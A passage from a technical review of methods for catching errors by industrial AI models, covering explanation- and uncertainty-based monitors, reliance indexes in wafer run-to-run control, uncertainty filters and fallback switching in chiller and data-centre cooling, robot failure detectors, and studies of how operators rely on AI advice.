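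The network misdiagnosed 5,755 test cases, about 14 percent of the total. The monitor flagged 5,068 of these, or 88 percent, and only 3.15 percent of the correct diagnoses. About 82 percent of the diagnoses it flagged were wrong, a far higher share than in the surface inspections. A later version by Shin, Bae and Lee (2025), described in *An approach to validating abnormal event diagnoses with Explainable AI*, flagged about 80 percent of misdiagnoses, also on simulator data.

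The 2024 test did not include a confidence threshold or an ensemble, so it does not show that the explanations were necessary. The researchers added 5 percent noise to the test data but only 1 percent to half of the training data. If the extra noise caused most of the misdiagnoses, a simple measure of noise might catch them too. The relevance scores also depend on the sensor readings, so the second classifier may partly work as a second diagnostic model. Training the same type of classifier on the raw readings and flagging its disagreements with the network would show how much the explanations contributed.

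Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, describe each photograph by comparing how well the network's internal features match pairs of concepts. If the photograph shows a truck, for example, the features should match "wheels" better than "ears". Eighteen concepts give a grid of 324 comparisons. A monitor flags an output if its grid overlaps more with the typical grid for wrong outputs than with the typical grid for correct ones.

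Overall, the monitor caught 16.3 percent of misclassifications and flagged 4.9 percent of correct outputs. The test portion contained about 40 errors and 1,200 correct outputs, so about one flag in ten marked an actual error. Hu and colleagues report catch rates of 50 to 100 percent for single classes, but each class had only a few errors. In the class for horses and similar animals, the monitor also flagged 92 percent of the correct outputs.

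A second model would have done much better on the same images. Hu and colleagues used the image model CLIP to relate the network's features to the concepts, but CLIP can also classify the photographs. It correctly classified 145 of the 163 images that the network got wrong, and misclassified only about 40 of the 4,837 that the network got right. Flagging every disagreement would therefore catch at least 89 percent of the network's errors and wrongly flag fewer than 1 percent of its correct classifications. The researchers consider CLIP too slow to run during operation, but a conveyor that delivers one housing every few seconds may leave enough time.

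Concepts can also improve on ordinary confidence scores. Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, rank concepts by how strongly an image activates them. They report that this reduced the false positive rate by 3.7 percent on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and by 9 percent on satellite images. An inspection line would need its own list of concepts, such as pores, scratches and casting seams.

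### Explaining the uncertainty itself

An engineer can also ask which inputs made the model uncertain. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) calculates how much each input contributes to the entropy of an output. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) does the same for the width of a conformal prediction interval.

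Suppose a soft sensor's interval for film thickness is usually 8 nanometres wide but is 20 for one wafer. Switching temperature from its typical value to this wafer's reading widens the interval by 2, switching pressure widens it by 8, and switching both widens it by 12. Averaged over the two orders in which they can be switched, temperature accounts for 3 of the extra 12 nanometres and pressure for 9, so a technician would check the pressure gauge first.

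Uncertainty can be harder to attribute than an ordinary output because it often depends on pairs of inputs. Suppose each model in an ensemble multiplies every reading *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results. The variance of the models' estimates is then

Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ Cov(*w*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ),

where Cov measures how two weights vary together across the ensemble. The terms with different *i* and *j* belong to pairs of sensors. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) points out that simple gradient methods can't account for such effects. A model with several outputs adds another complication, because its errors on them may be related. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) extends Shapley values to this case.

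These methods explain a flag that the uncertainty score has already raised. They don't catch additional errors, and the attribution pattern may barely change when something goes wrong. In *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation*, De Lucas Alvarez, Laux and colleagues (2026) studied networks that correct gyroscope drift on a spacecraft. They disturbed simulated sensor data with noise, vibration, extra drift and frozen readings. On average, the attributions of both the correction and its predicted variance stayed concentrated on the gyroscope, especially one of its axes, but disagreement among five networks rose clearly as the disturbances grew stronger.

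A monitor for changes in the average attributions would probably have missed these disturbances, while the ensemble would have detected them. But the experiment measured how well the scores separate disturbed data from normal data, not how well they separate wrong corrections from right ones. The researchers also say in one place that they did not use the disturbed data in training, and in another that they retrained the ensembles with the disturbances. If the networks were trained on the disturbances, their disagreement is weaker evidence of how they would respond to new ones.

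Disagreement among explanations is not a reliable sign of an error either. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) shows three versions of a network that all correctly classify a voltage signal with both a sag (a temporary drop) and flicker (repeated fluctuation). Their explanations disagree on whether the sag, the flicker or both led to the answer. A monitor that flagged such disagreements would flag a correct classification here.

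Averaging explanations over an ensemble may still make them more accurate. In *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) hid parts of simulated voltage signals and measured how the output changed. The ensemble's average explanation matched the known location of the disturbance better than the explanation from one network, although the gain varied with the type of disturbance. The study measured how well explanations locate disturbances, which is different from detecting wrong classifications.

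### Using explanations and uncertainty together

Some studies calculate both an explanation and an uncertainty estimate but use only the uncertainty to raise flags. Mohd Nor, Pedapati and colleagues (2022) tested this on real gas-turbine data in *Abnormality Detection and Failure Prediction Using Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*. They used SHAP to explain a network's outputs and to improve a separate model that predicts engine failures. To detect anomalies, they tracked the network's aleatoric uncertainty with a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small deviations until they become noticeable. The chart identified seven of eight anomalies, but all eight were disturbances in the turbine, so the test doesn't measure how many of the network's own errors the uncertainty would catch.

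*Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Human Error Detection* (Reddy, Gursel and colleagues, 2024) uses data from a physical nuclear test bed to detect mistakes by human operators, so it is not a test of AI monitoring. It uses entropy and mutual information to estimate how far to trust a model's classification of an operator's mistake, and SHAP to show which readings contributed to the model's accuracy and uncertainty. Kotla's related master's project, *Uncertainty-aware and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Identification of Human Errors* (2023), added LIME and ensembles for the same purpose.

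Both nuclear studies conclude that combining SHAP with entropy could explain errors better to operators. To use the combination as a monitor for AI, researchers would have to record when the model itself was wrong and test whether adding SHAP catches more of those cases than entropy alone.

### Testing what the explanation adds

The most direct comparison comes from simulated driving, where a network steers a car using camera images. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared two uncertainty methods, dropout and ensembles, with ThirdEye, a monitor that reduces each image's attention map to a single score. In more than 70 simulations with over 250 failures, the uncertainty methods detected 6 to 15 percent more failures than ThirdEye and a monitor based on an autoencoder, and needed less computation.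 Ensembles detected most failures without false alarms.

Steering a car is closer to industrial control than sorting photographs is. However, some of the failures happened in conditions the network had not been trained for, such as snow and darkness, where ensembles tend to work well. The result is weaker evidence about confident errors on ordinary input.

Even a plain confidence score is hard to beat. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that none of the common methods outperformed softmax confidence across a range of realistic failures. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found no advanced method that consistently beat it across datasets. A monitor that was not compared with softmax confidence, like the one for the simulated nuclear plant, may therefore look more useful than it is.

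A new score can also perform well alone but add little to an existing one. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested this for scores based on an image network's internal features. Comparing an image only with others of its predicted class, instead of with the whole training set, improved the ranking of errors by 5.6 percentage points. When the researchers combined the score with softmax confidence, this advantage shrank to about 0.2 points, because softmax confidence already contained most of the same information. The remaining improvement came from unusual variation in features that do little to distinguish the classes.

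Researchers could test explanations in the same way. They would give each case a confidence score, an ensemble score and an explanation score, then measure how many errors each score catches when all three flag the same number of cases. They would also combine the explanation score with the better of the two uncertainty scores and check whether the combination catches more errors than that uncertainty score alone. They should choose the thresholds and the weights for combining scores on production runs that are not used in the test.

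None of the studies above has done this for an industrial model. They show that explanations can find errors better than random flagging and can suggest which sensor to check, but not that explanations catch errors an equally strict uncertainty score would miss. Showing that would take a test with many more than 19 missed defects. Even if the combination caught every error that the uncertainty score caught, it would have to catch at least six more for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, since 2 × (1/2)⁶ is about 3 percent. If there were 50 errors in 10,000 housings and the uncertainty score caught 90 percent of the errors, only 5 would remain for the explanation to find. The plant would therefore need to know the true condition of at least 12,000 housings, and more if the explanation missed any of the remaining errors.

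## Acting on a doubtful output inside the control loop

A control loop can't pause for a person to inspect a doubtful output, so software has to handle it. The software can reduce how much the output changes the settings, rule out actions with uncertain consequences, or hand over to a conventional controller.

### Trusting an estimate less

Many chip-making tools have a run-to-run controller, which adjusts the recipe between one wafer and the next. Suppose a polishing tool should remove 100 nanometres of film and normally removes 2 nanometres a second, so the controller starts with a polishing time of 50 seconds. After each wafer it updates the tool's offset, which is how much more the tool removes than expected:

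new offset = *α* × (measured removal − expected removal) + (1 − *α*) × old offset.

The next polishing time is the target minus the offset, divided by the removal rate. The gain *α*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly one wafer affects the next. If the first wafer loses 104 nanometres and the gain is 0.35, the offset becomes 1.4 nanometres and the next polishing time is 49.3 seconds.

Plants measure only a sample of wafers, but a soft sensor can estimate the amount removed from every wafer within seconds. If it estimates 104 nanometres when the tool removed 100, the same correction makes the next wafer wrong by 1.4 nanometres. Kao, Cheng and colleagues warn in *Run-to-run control utilizing virtual metrology with reliance index* (2013) that using an unreliable estimate may be worse than using none.

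Their research group had already patented a way to score each estimate. Cheng, Chen and Su (2009), in *Method for evaluating reliance level of a virtual metrology system*, compare the soft sensor with a second model that learns from the same data by a different algorithm. For example, the soft sensor might be a neural network and the second model a linear regression. The method draws a bell curve of the same width around each prediction, and the reliance index is the area that the two curves share. This area is

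RI = 2Φ(−*d*/2),

where *d* is the gap between the predictions divided by the standard deviation of past measurements, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*.

Suppose past measurements have a standard deviation of 5 nanometres. If the network predicts 104 and the regression 101.5, *d* is 0.5 and the index is 0.80. If the regression predicts 99, the index falls to 0.62. To set the threshold, the engineer decides how large an error she can tolerate and calculates the index for two predictions that far apart. In this example, a threshold of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of about 3.9 nanometres.

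Like an ensemble, the index misses errors that both models share, such as those from a gauge that read too high while the plant collected the training data.

A similarity index adds a check on the inputs. It measures how far the tool's sensor readings are from past data, taking into account which sensors normally move together. If **z** lists how many standard deviations each reading is from its average, **R** holds the correlations between the sensors and *p* is the number of sensors, the index is

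**z**ᵀ**R**⁻¹**z** / *p*.

The 2009 patent leaves out the division by *p*, but a later patent adds it. Suppose two pressure gauges have a correlation of 0.9. If both read two standard deviations high, the index is 2.1. If one reads two standard deviations high and the other two low, the index is 40, because gauges that normally agree have moved in opposite directions.

By default, the threshold is two to three times the largest value in the training data. That is a loose limit, and one odd wafer in the training data would loosen it further. When a wafer's value exceeds the threshold, the engineer can check **z** to see which individual sensor readings have moved furthest.

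### Turning the two indexes into a gain

*Advanced process control system and method utilizing virtual metrology with reliance index* (Cheng, Kao and Wu, 2014) uses the scores to set the controller's gain. If either index fails its threshold, the gain is zero and the controller keeps its old offset. Otherwise, for the first 25 wafers after maintenance, the controller multiplies its normal gain by the reliance index. After that, it multiplies the normal gain by 1 minus the reliance index, because a stable process needs only small corrections. The table continues the example, in which the soft sensor estimates 104 nanometres.

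| Source of the value | Gain | New offset | Next polishing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measurement | 0.35 | 1.40 nm | 49.30 s |
| Estimate, index 0.80, first 25 wafers | 0.28 | 1.12 nm | 49.44 s |
| Estimate, index 0.80, later wafers | 0.07 | 0.28 nm | 49.86 s |
| Estimate, index 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 50.00 s |

Strangely, the rule for later wafers gives the most influence to the least reliable of the accepted estimates. An estimate with an index of 0.95 gets a gain of 0.0175, while one with an index of 0.72 gets 0.098.

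The patent tests the rule on a simulated polishing tool in five rounds of 600 wafers. It reports process capability, which is the distance from the average thickness to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations. A higher value is better.

| Feedback to the controller | Process capability | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Every wafer measured | 1.80 | 0.80% |
| Estimates at full gain | 1.65 | 0.87% |
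| Gain × index | 1.72 | 0.84% |
| Gain × (1 − index) | 1.80 | 0.83% |
| Switch from index to 1 − index after 25 wafers | 1.78 | 0.82% |

The zero-gain rule helped on individual wafers. At wafer 50 of the first round, a simulated disturbance produced a bad estimate. The controller without the indexes acted on it and pushed wafer 51 off target, while the versions with the indexes ignored it.

It is less clear that the index is a good way to set the gain for accepted estimates. Multiplying by 1 minus the index always gives a gain below 0.105 here, and a small gain averages out random errors however it is set. The simulation did not include a small constant gain with the same zero-gain rule, so the improvement from 1.72 to 1.80 may have nothing to do with reliability.

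A small gain also makes the controller slow to follow real changes. If the tool removes 0.1 nanometres more with each wafer, the controller's offset lags by 0.1 divided by the gain, which is 0.3 nanometres at a gain of 0.35 and 1.4 nanometres at 0.07. In the first simulated round, using 1 minus the index straight after maintenance gave an average error of 2.52 percent over the first 25 wafers, compared with 1.35 percent using the index itself.

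A Gaussian process supplies an estimate and its variance together, so it needs no second model. *Gaussian Process Regression for Virtual Metrology-enabled Run-to-Run Control in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Wan and McLoone, 2017) uses the variance to adjust the same kind of gain. In a polishing case study, this adjustment controlled the process better than methods that ignored the reliability of the estimates.

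One textbook way to make such an adjustment comes from the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements:

gain = *P* / (*P* + *s*²),

where *P* is the variance of the controller's current offset and *s*² is the variance of the new estimate. With *P* at 4, an estimate with a standard deviation of 1 nanometre gets a gain of 0.8, and one with a standard deviation of 4 gets 0.2. This rule always gives more influence to the more certain estimate. With a Gaussian process, however, a new polishing pad that changes the result but not the sensor readings would leave the variance too low and the gain too high.

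The plant can also respond to a high variance by measuring the wafer. In *A Comparative Study of Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Methods and Novel Algorithmic Framework*, Han, Miller and colleagues (2025) use the variance to choose which wafers to measure. On a public polishing dataset, their method tracked drift with fewer measurements. In 2024, Schmitt found only a few examples of virtual metrology that estimated its own uncertainty.

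### Excluding risky actions in a cooling plant

A controller that chooses between actions can take uncertainty into account before it acts. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes such a controller for chiller plants, which cool the water for a building's air conditioning. Researchers at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built it with Trane, a maker of building control systems. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model uses the results of past actions to learn which ones to choose.

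Ten neural networks predict what each possible action would do over the next 15 minutes. They predict the plant's energy use and 24 other quantities that have limits, such as the highest water temperature. The controller makes a decision every five minutes:

1. It samples up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy 59 fixed rules, such as the allowed range of each set-point.
2. For each combination, it calculates the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the ten networks' predictions.
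3. It keeps a combination only if *μ* + *σ* stays within the limit for every one of the 24 quantities. (For a lower limit, it uses *μ* − *σ*.)
4. From those left, it picks the combination with the lowest energy prediction after adding one standard deviation as a penalty.

The table works through this for four invented actions and a single limit, a water temperature of at most 7.0 °C.

| Action | Highest temperature, *μ* + *σ* | Within the limit? | Power use, *μ* + *σ* |
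|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.8 + 0.1 = 6.9 °C | Yes | 410 + 10 = 420 kW |
| B | 6.7 + 0.5 = 7.2 °C | No | 380 + 10 = 390 kW |
| C | 6.2 + 0.2 = 6.4 °C | Yes | 400 + 40 = 440 kW |
| D | 7.1 + 0.1 = 7.2 °C | No | 370 + 10 = 380 kW |

The controller picks A. Without the standard deviations, it would have picked B, whose predicted temperature is lower than A's but much less certain. C has a lower average power prediction than A, but the controller doesn't pick it because of the penalty.

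In 5 percent of decisions, the controller explores to collect more varied training data. In those decisions, it subtracts the energy uncertainty instead of adding it, so C ranks above A. It never explores B or D, because the temperature filter still applies and uncertainty about a limit always counts against an action.

The penalty matters because the controller searches many actions. If the networks badly underestimate the energy use of 1 action in 1,000, a search of 100,000 actions includes 100 of them, and choosing the lowest prediction tends to select one. The penalty removes such an action only if the networks' predictions for it differ.

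A margin of one standard deviation is also fairly small. If the errors followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, an action that only just passed the filter would break the limit 16 percent of the time. The real risk could be higher, since disagreement between networks doesn't measure noise in the process.

### Results and manual corrections

Luo and colleagues tested the controller for three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. They alternated it daily with Trane's conventional controller and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The savings were about 9 percent at one site and 13 percent at the other. Trane had already tuned the conventional controller, so the savings over an ordinary one might have been larger.

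The AI controller kept within the 24 limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. Some limits were too tight, and both controllers broke them until the researchers and Trane corrected the limits. This shows that the filter was compatible with normal operation, but not that it was safer than the rules it replaced.

The system also needed a lot of manual work. Sometimes the limits conflicted and the filter left no actions, so engineers had to find the conflict and relax a limit. They also used hand-written rules instead of the networks to set the number of running chillers, because a chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

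The uncertainty filter could not have caught the most serious problem. The conventional controller had used nearly the same settings throughout the historical data, so early versions of the model learned to predict from the weather and other readings alone. Such a model gives every action the same prediction. If all ten networks do this, the standard deviation of their predictions is also the same for every action, so the filter can't distinguish a risky action from a safe one.

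The researchers found this by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as cooling experts expected. For example, running two chillers instead of one should use more energy when demand is low. They turned a few dozen such relationships into automatic tests, and the combined score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new version. This simple kind of explanation check revealed a fault that did not show in the usual accuracy score. They fixed it by cutting the number of sensor inputs from 176 to 50, giving each group of predictions its own inputs, and training only on data from days when the AI controller was running.

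The controller also learned to correct for a faulty thermometer. One chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one used for the 45 °F limit, so the controller set the chiller to 47 °F. That was right until somebody recalibrated the chiller's thermometer. All ten networks could then agree on a set-point that was too warm, and daily retraining might take a while to correct it, since a day adds only about 300 records to the 10,000 from the previous month.

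### Cooling systems since then

There is little published evidence of wider use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the work with Trane as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites Zhan and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that a model trained on stored data achieved savings of 14 to 21 percent in a working data centre. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), researchers rarely connect prediction accuracy to the energy a plant saves.

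Some newer products stay out of the control loop. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) reports that Phaidra is installing AI agents across Aligned's data centres. The agents can read plant data and advise staff but can't change settings. Trane Technologies has announced a predictive controller that uses a neural network to forecast a building's behaviour, but describes it as a research milestone.

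### Switching to a fallback in Google's data centres

The cooling controller for commercial buildings grew out of one for Google's own data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how that system moved from advising operators to controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud use readings from thousands of sensors to predict the effect of possible actions.

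One of the system's eight safeguards is to remove low-confidence actions before acting. The system checks the remaining actions against the operators' limits, and the data centre's local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits. The system continuously monitors the limits and keeps the cloud and the data centre in constant communication. If the AI breaks a limit, control moves smoothly and automatically to a neutral state. Conventional rules are available as a backup, and operators can override the AI at any time.

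In the Trane buildings, the conventional controller took over when the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or produced no valid action. Staff at either company could also switch the AI off. In each case, the AI could return only after Trane's staff flipped a switch.

A backup controller can cause a jolt if it has been idle. Suppose it opens a cooling valve according to

valve opening = 2 × (temperature error in °C) + *I*,

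where *I* is a stored term that builds up as long as an error persists. The AI is holding the valve at 60 percent, and the temperature is 3 °C too high. If *I* kept building up while the backup was disconnected, it may have reached 94, and the valve will jump to 100 percent at the moment of switching. To prevent this, the backup sets *I* to 54 just before it takes over. Its first command is then 6 + 54 = 60 percent, and it adjusts the valve gradually from there.

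When the AI controls only set-points, the plant can move from the AI's value to the conventional one in small steps. If the AI has set the cooling water to 9 °C and the conventional rules give 6 °C, a change of 0.1 °C a minute takes half an hour. During that time the plant is still running close to a setting the monitor has flagged as doubtful, which is acceptable when only the uncertainty has risen and every reading is normal. If the temperature is about to cross a limit, the plant should switch at once, despite the jolt.

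### Preventing repeated switching

An uncertainty score that hovers around its threshold can make the plant switch back and forth between two controllers every few minutes. This wears out valves and compressors. It can also destabilise the process, because switching at the wrong moments may cause growing oscillations even if each controller is stable on its own.

The usual remedy is two thresholds and a minimum waiting time. For example, the plant could switch to the fallback when the standard deviation of the predicted temperature rises above 0.5 °C, and return to the AI only after it has stayed below 0.3 °C for an hour. The waiting time should be longer than the process takes to settle. When Luo and colleagues compared their controllers, they left out the first two hours after every handover so that the effects of one controller would not distort the results of the other.

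Even with two thresholds, the plant can get stuck in a slow cycle. The AI gradually moves the plant into conditions missing from its training data, the uncertainty rises, and the conventional controller takes over. When the plant returns to familiar conditions, the uncertainty falls and the AI takes over again and repeats the same move. To break the cycle, the software can count handovers and keep the AI switched off after, say, the third one in a day, until an engineer has found the cause. Requiring a person to restart the AI every time, as Trane did, also breaks the cycle but loses more of the savings when the flags are false.

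### Safety filters that ignore confidence

A safety filter checks the action itself, regardless of the model's confidence, so it can stop a harmful action that an uncertainty score would miss because the model is confident. The simplest filter is a fixed limit on each command and on how fast it may change. Google's local check and the checks in Trane's building systems are of this kind, and Trane's could also modify an action before passing it on.

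A fixed limit can be too crude when an action is safe in one situation and dangerous in another. A predictive filter checks whether the fallback could still rescue the plant after the proposed action. For a heated vessel, it could require

*T* + *r* × (*c* + *d*) ≤ *T*(max),

where *T* is the current temperature, *r* is the fastest rate at which the action could heat the vessel, *c* is the time until the next decision and *d* is the time emergency cooling needs to take effect. Suppose the limit is 90 °C, the action heats the vessel by up to 3 °C a minute, decisions come every minute and cooling takes two minutes. At 80 °C the worst case is 80 + 3 × 3 = 89 °C, so the filter allows the action. At 82 °C the worst case is 91 °C, and the filter refuses it or reduces the heating until it fits.

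The result of a decision can depend on where the safety rule is applied. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* describes a cooling controller that learned by imitation and had its actions corrected afterwards. It broke temperature limits far less often than a controller that was only penalized for this during training, and it still saved substantial power.

A filter can miss hazards because it relies on the sensor. If the thermometer reads 3 °C low, the filter would approve the action at a true temperature of 83 °C, with a worst case of 92 °C. It also covers only the hazards that somebody has written down. If an engineer assumes the worst about every quantity, the filter may refuse most useful actions. For these reasons, the filter can't replace the plant's independent safety system.

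### Stopping a robot that is about to fail

Learned robot controllers need fast checks because a small error can lead to a collision or a dropped part within seconds. Many recent controllers are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. Engineers often use a separate detector that takes the model's internal features and calculates a failure score at every step.

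A fixed threshold works poorly for such a score, because the score may be high at some moments, such as when the gripper closes, even in a successful run. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses a conformal threshold that is based on successful runs and varies over the course of the task. In a simple version, an engineer averages the score at each moment over some successful runs, then records 99 more successful runs. For each of the 99, she finds the largest amount by which the score exceeds that average. If the 95th smallest of these amounts is 0.2, the detector stops the robot whenever the score is more than 0.2 above the average for that moment.

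A new successful run has at most a 5 percent chance of a false flag, provided that it resembles the recorded ones. For a robot that finishes a task every 30 seconds, this allows 144 false stops a day. The threshold doesn't guarantee anything about missed failures, because it was set without data from failed runs. *FailureSpot* therefore tests its detector on tasks outside the training set and compares the time of each flag with the time the failure began.

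How often the model plans again affects how quickly a flag can help. Of the three models in that study, π0 plans 50 actions at a time and carries out 5 before planning again, while OpenVLA plans and carries out one at a time. Suppose a robot carries out 10 actions a second and its arm moves at half a metre a second. If the detector raises a flag during the first of five actions but can intervene only when the model plans again, the arm travels another 20 centimetres. The detector therefore needs a way to interrupt actions already planned.

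Lighting, objects and camera positions can change after the engineer sets the threshold. *SAFECAST* (2026) includes deliberately altered scenes in both training and calibration to prepare the detector for such changes. This can help with the kinds of change included, but others may occur in a factory.

The robot models are not yet ready for most factories. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) assessed 324 models against 149 industrial criteria, including safety and real-time operation. They used a language model to make the 48,276 judgements and checked it against experts. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and were typically strong in a few areas and weak in the rest.

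### Finding out what the uncertainty estimate contributed

Google's system improved cooling efficiency by 12 percent at its launch and by about 30 percent nine months later, compared with the period before AI control. Gamble and Gao describe its operation as safe and dependable. But all eight safeguards were in place together, and Google had also restricted the AI to a narrow range of settings, so this record doesn't show whether the uncertainty estimate helped.

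Suppose an AI controller makes 105,000 decisions in a year, the uncertainty filter changes 500 of them, and the plant never breaks a limit. If the local control system would have rejected 480 of the original actions and the other 20 would have been harmless, the filter prevented nothing and may have wasted energy. But if 10 of those 20 would have overheated the servers, the filter was essential. The record of temperatures and energy use would be the same in both cases, because the plant never carried out the original actions.

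A controller like the one in the Trane buildings already calculates a mean and a standard deviation for every action, so it can safely log the action it would have chosen without the standard deviations. Engineers could then count how often uncertainty changed the decision and how often another safeguard would have blocked the alternative. Finding out what the alternative would have done to the plant requires a simulator or a live comparison.

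A live comparison takes a long time. Suppose a plant alternates between days with and without the uncertainty filter, keeping every other safeguard in place. If energy use varies by 5 percent from day to day after adjusting for the weather, the plant needs about 390 days of each kind, or more than two years in total, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 1 percentage point. Detecting a difference in rare limit violations could take even longer. Luo and colleagues had three months at each site, which they say was not enough time to test their system with individual parts removed.

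## Handing a doubtful output to an operator

When a decision can wait a few minutes, the plant can pass a doubtful output to a person. This works only if the person notices the flag, has time to act, and can judge the output using information the model lacked. For example, an inspector can turn a pump housing over under a lamp and see what the camera missed, but she may do no better than the network if she gets only the same glare-obscured photograph.

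The overall error rate doesn't show whether a person is helping. Someone who accepts every output of a model that is right 95 percent of the time will also be right 95 percent of the time, without catching a single error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore separates over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

### Factory workers with heatmaps

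In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 experienced workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland to judge the same 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects such as missing components. An AI system gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100, and a score below 90 suggested a defect. A randomly chosen group of workers also saw a heatmap of the suspicious areas.

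Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9 percent of wrong AI verdicts, compared with 86.4 percent for workers without them. They also accepted 98.6 percent of correct verdicts, compared with 93.5 percent for the workers without heatmaps.

The AI's reported accuracy implies that it made only five errors, passing two defective boards and rejecting three good ones. The table converts the percentages into average numbers of boards per worker.

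| | AI alone | Worker without heatmap | Worker with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI verdicts left uncorrected | 5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Right AI verdicts overruled | 0 | 12.7 | 2.7 |
| Total errors | 5 | 13.4 | 2.9 |
| Defective boards approved | 2 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Workers without heatmaps did worse than the AI alone. They corrected four of its five errors but overruled about 13 correct verdicts. Heatmaps helped mainly by preventing these mistaken overrides. Even with heatmaps, workers approved about as many defective boards as the AI alone, though mostly different ones, and improved on it only by rejecting fewer good boards.

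Both groups took about five seconds per board, so the heatmaps didn't slow the workers down. But the workers reviewed every board, whereas a monitor would send them only the doubtful ones, which are probably harder to judge.

### When heatmaps make wrong verdicts harder to reject

Senoner and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps again led people to accept more of the AI's correct verdicts, 82.1 percent compared with 72.4 percent without them. But the radiologists also overruled fewer of its wrong verdicts, 50.8 percent compared with 57.7 percent. The AI made only five errors here too, so this drop amounts to about one image for every three radiologists and could be due to chance.

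Expertise probably doesn't explain the different results. When the researchers gave the circuit-board task to non-experts online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on good boards and the accuracy on defective ones) by 6.3 percentage points, close to the 7.7 points for factory workers. Time pressure is also unlikely to explain them, because the radiologists used only 10 of the roughly 42 seconds they had per image.

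A more likely explanation is how easily people could check the answer. A heatmap on a circuit board can point to an empty space where the worker can see that a component is missing. On an X-ray, it points to a shadow, and the radiologist still has to decide whether the shadow is a lesion. A cracked housing on a table is more like the circuit board, while a suspected fault inside a sealed valve is more like the X-ray.

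Other research is consistent with this explanation. In a question-answering experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12 percent. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial tasks, cites earlier work that links over-reliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations.

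Medical studies show that an explanation can also be useless or harmful. Cabitza (2023) calls this the "white-box paradox". In the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 76 of 87 comparisons between people with and without AI had positive results, but explanations and uncertainty displays had both good and bad effects.

### Control rooms and fault diagnosis

There is less evidence from control rooms. Cho and Lee's *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* notes that there has been little discussion of how to present AI diagnoses to nuclear operators. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) reports a study in which 92 people, mostly chemical-engineering students, handled alarms in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The four groups of 23 had different levels of support, and only one had an AI assistant.

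An AI assistant can make operators faster but less aware of what the plant is doing. On a simulated chemical plant, volunteers with an assistant took about 63 seconds to switch a faulty nitrogen supply to manual control, compared with 267 seconds for those using ordinary procedures. In a more complex scenario, the difference in speed was not statistically significant. The volunteers with the assistant scored lower when asked about the state of the plant during the task. Lower awareness makes wrong advice harder to recognise, though it may do no harm when the advice is right.

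Operators may also fail to notice that an AI component has become less accurate. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025), 30 people diagnosed anomalies, each working with an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy. Explanations improved performance and trust. The agent's accuracy affected performance but had no significant effect on trust, although ten people per accuracy level may be too few to detect one.

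Explanations may be most useful when the AI is unsure. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), people diagnosed simulated spacecraft faults and did worse when the AI agent was uncertain. Giving them numerical likelihoods and detailed justifications instead of verbal likelihoods helped most in those cases. The researchers changed both at once, so it is unclear which one helped.

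Long experience with a reliable system can also make operators less watchful. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues from evidence in aviation, medicine and nuclear work that experts check less for themselves when automation is accurate, and so become less likely to detect its errors. In an experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

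### Displaying the uncertainty

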